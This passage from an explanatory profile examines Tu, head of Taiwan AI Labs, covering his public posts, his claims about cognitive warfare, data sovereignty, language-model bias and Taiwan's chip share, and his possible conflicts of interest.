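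The count of 641 is also a poor measure of influence. In a separate dispute that month, Taiwan's government had reported almost 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, which removed them but replied that they had published no election posts and that most had no followers, according to 曾 (2026), in *中國疑大舉介入台灣選舉！《路透》揭2700可疑帳號、AI影片鎖定沈伯*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Views are a better measure. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese think tank, found that posts from just 100 suspected China-linked accounts had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Its finding about China does not contradict Taiwan AI Labs' finding, since the two studied different campaigns.

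Nobody seems to have challenged the Blue Sky study directly in the few days since it appeared, but the field as a whole has critics. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Misinformation in Taiwan*, the anthropologist Mei-Chun Lee reports objections to the way a security approach treats dissent. Schneider argues that the language of warfare feeds the anxiety and polarisation that manipulators exploit, and that people who sincerely hold contested views may feel under attack. Schneider also warns that groups short of money can come to depend on particular funders, or appear to. The missing details about who funds the lab matter more because it studies elections than they would for a maker of transcription apps.

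## What public roles has Tu held since 2017, and what has Tu argued?

Besides running the lab, Tu has held posts at a foundation, an industry alliance, a telephone company, a culture agency and two government programmes. The PTS biography, written for a talk in 2025, lists all six without dates. Other records help date two of them.

| Post | Years on record | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, Taiwan AI Development Foundation | 2025 | Leads the board |
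| President, federated learning industry alliance | 2025 | Represents the members |
| Independent director, Chunghwa Telecom | 2023–2025 | One vote, plus audit duties |
| Director, Taiwan Creative Content Agency | 2019, 2025 | One vote of 15 on the first board |
| Adviser, Asia Silicon Valley plan | 2025 | Advice only |
| Adviser, digital economy programme (DIGI+) | 2025 | Advice only |

### The foundation and the alliance

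The chair of a Taiwanese foundation leads its board and represents it externally. If this foundation is the lab's legal entity, as seems likely, Tu chairs the board that is supposed to oversee his work. That is common in non-profits whose founder is still active, but it makes the other directors more important as a check. Tu told La Razón and other Spanish-language media in December 2026 that his organisation's directors include a former science minister, whom the newspaper does not name. He also said it has about 2,000 members. The lab has only about a hundred employees, so he was probably counting the alliance's members.

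The alliance (台灣聯合學習產業大聯盟) promotes federated learning. PTS describes its purpose as "the pooling of data samples", which is misleading because the samples stay where they are. An alliance can help hospitals and companies agree on the data formats that the method requires. Its president can convene them but cannot compel them to join.

Tu said in the same interview that public bodies, President Lai Ching-te and the economy minister support the creation of a federated AI alliance. Since he was already president of such an alliance in 2025, he may have meant a larger or more official version. The support could include money or be only an endorsement. La Razón calls Taiwan the first country with a federated AI alliance. This is true at most of national alliances, because ten drug companies had already begun training models together in 2019 in the European project MELLODDY.

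### Chunghwa Telecom

Chunghwa Telecom is Taiwan's largest integrated telecommunications company. According to National Taiwan University's *Chunghwa Telecom*, the company also sells cloud computing, information security and data services to businesses and is expanding into AI. The state is its largest shareholder, with about 35%.

Tu was an independent director of Chunghwa Telecom by 2023. An independent director votes on company business like any other director but may not have a management job or a major business tie with the company. Under Taiwan's securities law, the independent directors also form the audit committee, which reviews the accounts, major asset deals and matters in which a director has a personal interest. Of Tu's posts, this one carries the most formal power over a large organisation, though an independent director cannot decide anything alone. Tracenable's *Chunghwa Telecom's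 Board Composition Data* counts 13 directors in February 2026, five of them independent, but gives no names, so it does not show whether Tu was still among them.

### The culture agency

The premier approved the first board of the Taiwan Creative Content Agency (TAICCA) on 28 May 2019, and Taiwan's Ministry of Culture lists Tu among the members under another romanisation, Du Yi-jin. TAICCA is a public body that supports film, pop music, publishing, games, fashion and design. It helps companies find finance, train people, sell abroad and protect their intellectual property. It also promotes the use of new technology in culture, which is presumably why the government wanted someone from an AI lab.

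TAICCA announced in August 2019 that it would use NT$10 billion from the National Development Fund to attract private investment to the industry. By May 2025 it had invested in more than 100 projects, and the government had approved a second NT$10 billion, according to ContentAsia's *Sue Wang succeeds Homme Tsai at Taiwan’s TAICCA* (2025).

Tu had limited influence over that money. By law, at least half the directors must come from government agencies. On the first board they held eight of the 15 seats, so the other seven directors, including the chair and Tu, could not outvote them. The private-sector directors had one separate task, to form a panel and nominate the agency's president, subject to the full board's approval.

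Directors serve three-year terms, so Tu must have been reappointed if he was still a director in 2025. He may have left that May, when the agency got a new chair and board. ContentAsia's partial list of the new members does not include him.

### The two advisory posts

According to the Chinese text of the PTS biography, Tu sat on committees of advisers from outside government for the two government programmes. These committees comment on plans that ministers and officials then decide. The English part uses the less precise word "consultant", which could suggest paid contract work.

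The government launched the Asia Silicon Valley plan in 2016 to support start-ups and the "internet of things" (everyday devices that exchange data over a network). DIGI+ covered digital infrastructure, skills and industry. The second phase of Asia Silicon Valley was due to end in 2024 and DIGI+ in 2025, so both seats have probably lapsed. Tu most likely still holds his posts at the foundation and the alliance, since both are closely tied to the lab and he was promoting the alliance as late as December 2026.

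### From cooperation to sovereignty

In October 2018 Tu told a technology association in Taipei that the trade war between the United States and China was an opportunity. He said that American companies had begun to invest in Taiwan and that Taiwanese engineers could now show the world what they could do. Taiwan News reports that he called Taiwan an ideal place for international cooperation on AI.

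Eight years later he still describes Taiwan as central to the AI industries of both powers, but he talks much more about protecting it from them. He now considers cognitive warfare, meaning organised attempts to shape what a population believes, Taiwan's biggest problem. His team has built a system that he says collects all the information on social platforms about the topics people are discussing. No outsider can collect everything, because platforms restrict access and many conversations are private.

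It is hard to test whether cognitive warfare is Taiwan's largest problem. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.1 million pieces of "controversial information" in 2024, up from about 1.3 million in 2023, which supports the idea that the problem is growing. But the count does not measure influence, and China's military pressure is another obvious candidate for the largest problem.

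### Checking AI, and staying in charge of it

Tu told TaiwanPlus in 2025 that AI must be "verifiable, traceable, and auditable before you use it". These terms usually mean that people can check whether a result is correct and trace it to the model and data that produced it, and that outsiders can examine how the system was built and how it has behaved. Tu said this was needed because language models write convincingly enough to "deepfake a lot of stories". In 2026 he added that AI should be responsible and explainable.

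These standards are reasonable but hard to combine with federated learning, because an outside auditor could not inspect the records used to train a shared model. Each hospital could audit its own records and publish the results, but nobody would see all the records. Tu presents traceability and federated learning as parts of one approach without saying how he would resolve this conflict.

He also said in 2025 that "AI will not replace humans because humans will be the boss of AI", and that human creativity and investigative ability would remain irreplaceable. But human control does not by itself prevent replacement, since a company's managers can be fully in charge of an AI system and still use it to replace their staff. Tu also assumes that people can keep control of much more capable systems, which is a separate question.

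### Data and the five parts of sovereignty

In December 2026, Tu warned companies that when they use services such as ChatGPT or Bing, the search engine he once worked on, all their data passes to the AI company. He said the AI then learns their customer data, trade secrets and know-how, and the companies end up working for the AI for free.

The first half of this claim is largely right, since a cloud service has to receive whatever the user types. The second half depends on the contract. OpenAI has said since 2023 that it does not train on data from its business products or API by default, while people using ordinary ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A company whose employees paste documents into personal accounts runs the risk Tu describes. A company with a business contract mainly has to trust the provider to keep its promise and protect the data it stores.

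His alternative is to run the AI on the institution's own premises, as the lab proposes with FedGPT. He places this within a broader idea of technological sovereignty, which according to La Razón has five parts:

- data
- computing power
- infrastructure
- governance
- the model

Tu said the scheme also protects companies when technology changes, because they can replace the model and keep their data. This reasoning is sound. A hospital can switch suppliers fairly easily if it keeps its own well-organised records, but may find it expensive to leave if its records are stored in a supplier's system.

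Taiwan is much stronger in some of the five than in others. It makes the chips, but American companies such as Nvidia design most of them and decide who gets them, subject to US export rules. Taiwan also depends on others for models. TAIDE, the government's project for a Taiwanese language model, began by adapting Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Taiwan controls how it uses and adjusts the model, but not how Meta trained the original.

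### Do a model's answers follow the language of the question?

Tu told the journalists that a language model will give the American view when asked in English and the Chinese view when asked in Chinese. He said answers also differ between the traditional characters used in Taiwan and the simplified ones used in China. For example, a Chinese model will not discuss the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, agrees that China is a peaceful country, and describes Taiwan as a troubled island that keeps challenging stability. He concluded that results depend on the team that trained the model.

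That conclusion does not quite fit the claim. If the training team determines the answer, a Chinese model should lean towards Beijing even in English, but if the language determines it, even an American model should lean towards Beijing in Chinese. Researchers have found evidence for both effects.

Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The same model's assessments differed between Chinese and English, and assessments also differed between Western and non-Western models.

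A later study suggests that a model's developer strongly affects its answers on sensitive Chinese politics, whatever the language. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, in Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama. The Chinese models were still more restrictive than the American ones when questioned in English. Tu is right that language can shift an answer, but his rule is too simple, because switching to English would only partly avoid a Chinese model's censorship.

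Tu's explanation of Chinese law is also partly right. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means following the Communist Party on political questions. Contrary to his claim, no Chinese law makes all data the property of the state. But the law gives the authorities broad powers to demand data, so a foreign company might have similar worries either way.

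Tu's comparison with ChatGPT is weaker. He said ChatGPT gives almost no information that would harm the United States, whereas Chinese models do criticise the US. His claim about ChatGPT cannot be true in general, because it readily discusses the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the false claims that preceded the invasion of Iraq.

### How many AI chips does Taiwan make?

In 2025 Tu said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, made more than 90% of AI chips in Taiwan. In December 2026 he put Taiwan's share of the advanced chips used in AI at 100%.

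The lower figure is plausible. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their main AI processors, and most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan. A similar number has circulated since 2021, when the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. That estimate also covered phone processors, so it does not measure AI chips alone. The same two organisations later put the share at 69% for 2022.

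The higher figure is wrong. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since about the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, then Nvidia's main line of AI processors. In China, SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Tu raised his figure while production was spreading to other countries, though Taiwan's position is still strong enough to support his broader argument without the exaggeration.

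### Do the roles conflict?

Tu's public positions match what his lab offers. He warns companies that foreign chatbots take their data, and the lab markets a model they can run in-house. He also asks for official support for federated learning, which the lab develops. Officials should therefore not treat his advice on the subject as neutral, although the overlap does not make him wrong, and he may well have built these products because he already held these views.

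Tu is openly an advocate as president of the alliance, so the overlap there is easy to see. Advisory committees likewise exist partly to gather views from people in the industry. The board seats need more care because directors help make decisions that can benefit someone financially.

Tu's role at TAICCA overlaps with the lab's work, because the agency invests in music and in new technology for culture, and Tu wants the lab to help Taiwan's music companies use AI. A grant to one of those companies could become income for the lab or a partner. Taiwan's conflict-of-interest law treats directors of such agencies as public officials. Since 2018 it has generally barred organisations that these directors head, including non-profits, from receiving the agency's subsidies or contracts, with exceptions for open procedures in which the connection is disclosed. It is unclear whether the lab ever applied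 for the agency's money.

Tu's role as an independent director of Chunghwa Telecom could create a conflict of interest if the company buys from the lab, works with it or competes with it. Chunghwa sells cloud and AI services to the kind of customers that FedGPT is meant for. A substantial contract between the company and the lab could end Tu's independent status, and he would have to stay out of any vote on it.

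There is still a good case for appointing him. Few people in Taiwan have managed large AI teams, and a board that excluded everyone with a stake in AI might have nobody left who understood it. The lab's non-profit status is also some reassurance, though a non-profit still gains income and influence from its contracts. Publishing the lab's funders and customers, along with the votes from which Tu withdrew, would let outsiders judge whether the safeguards work.
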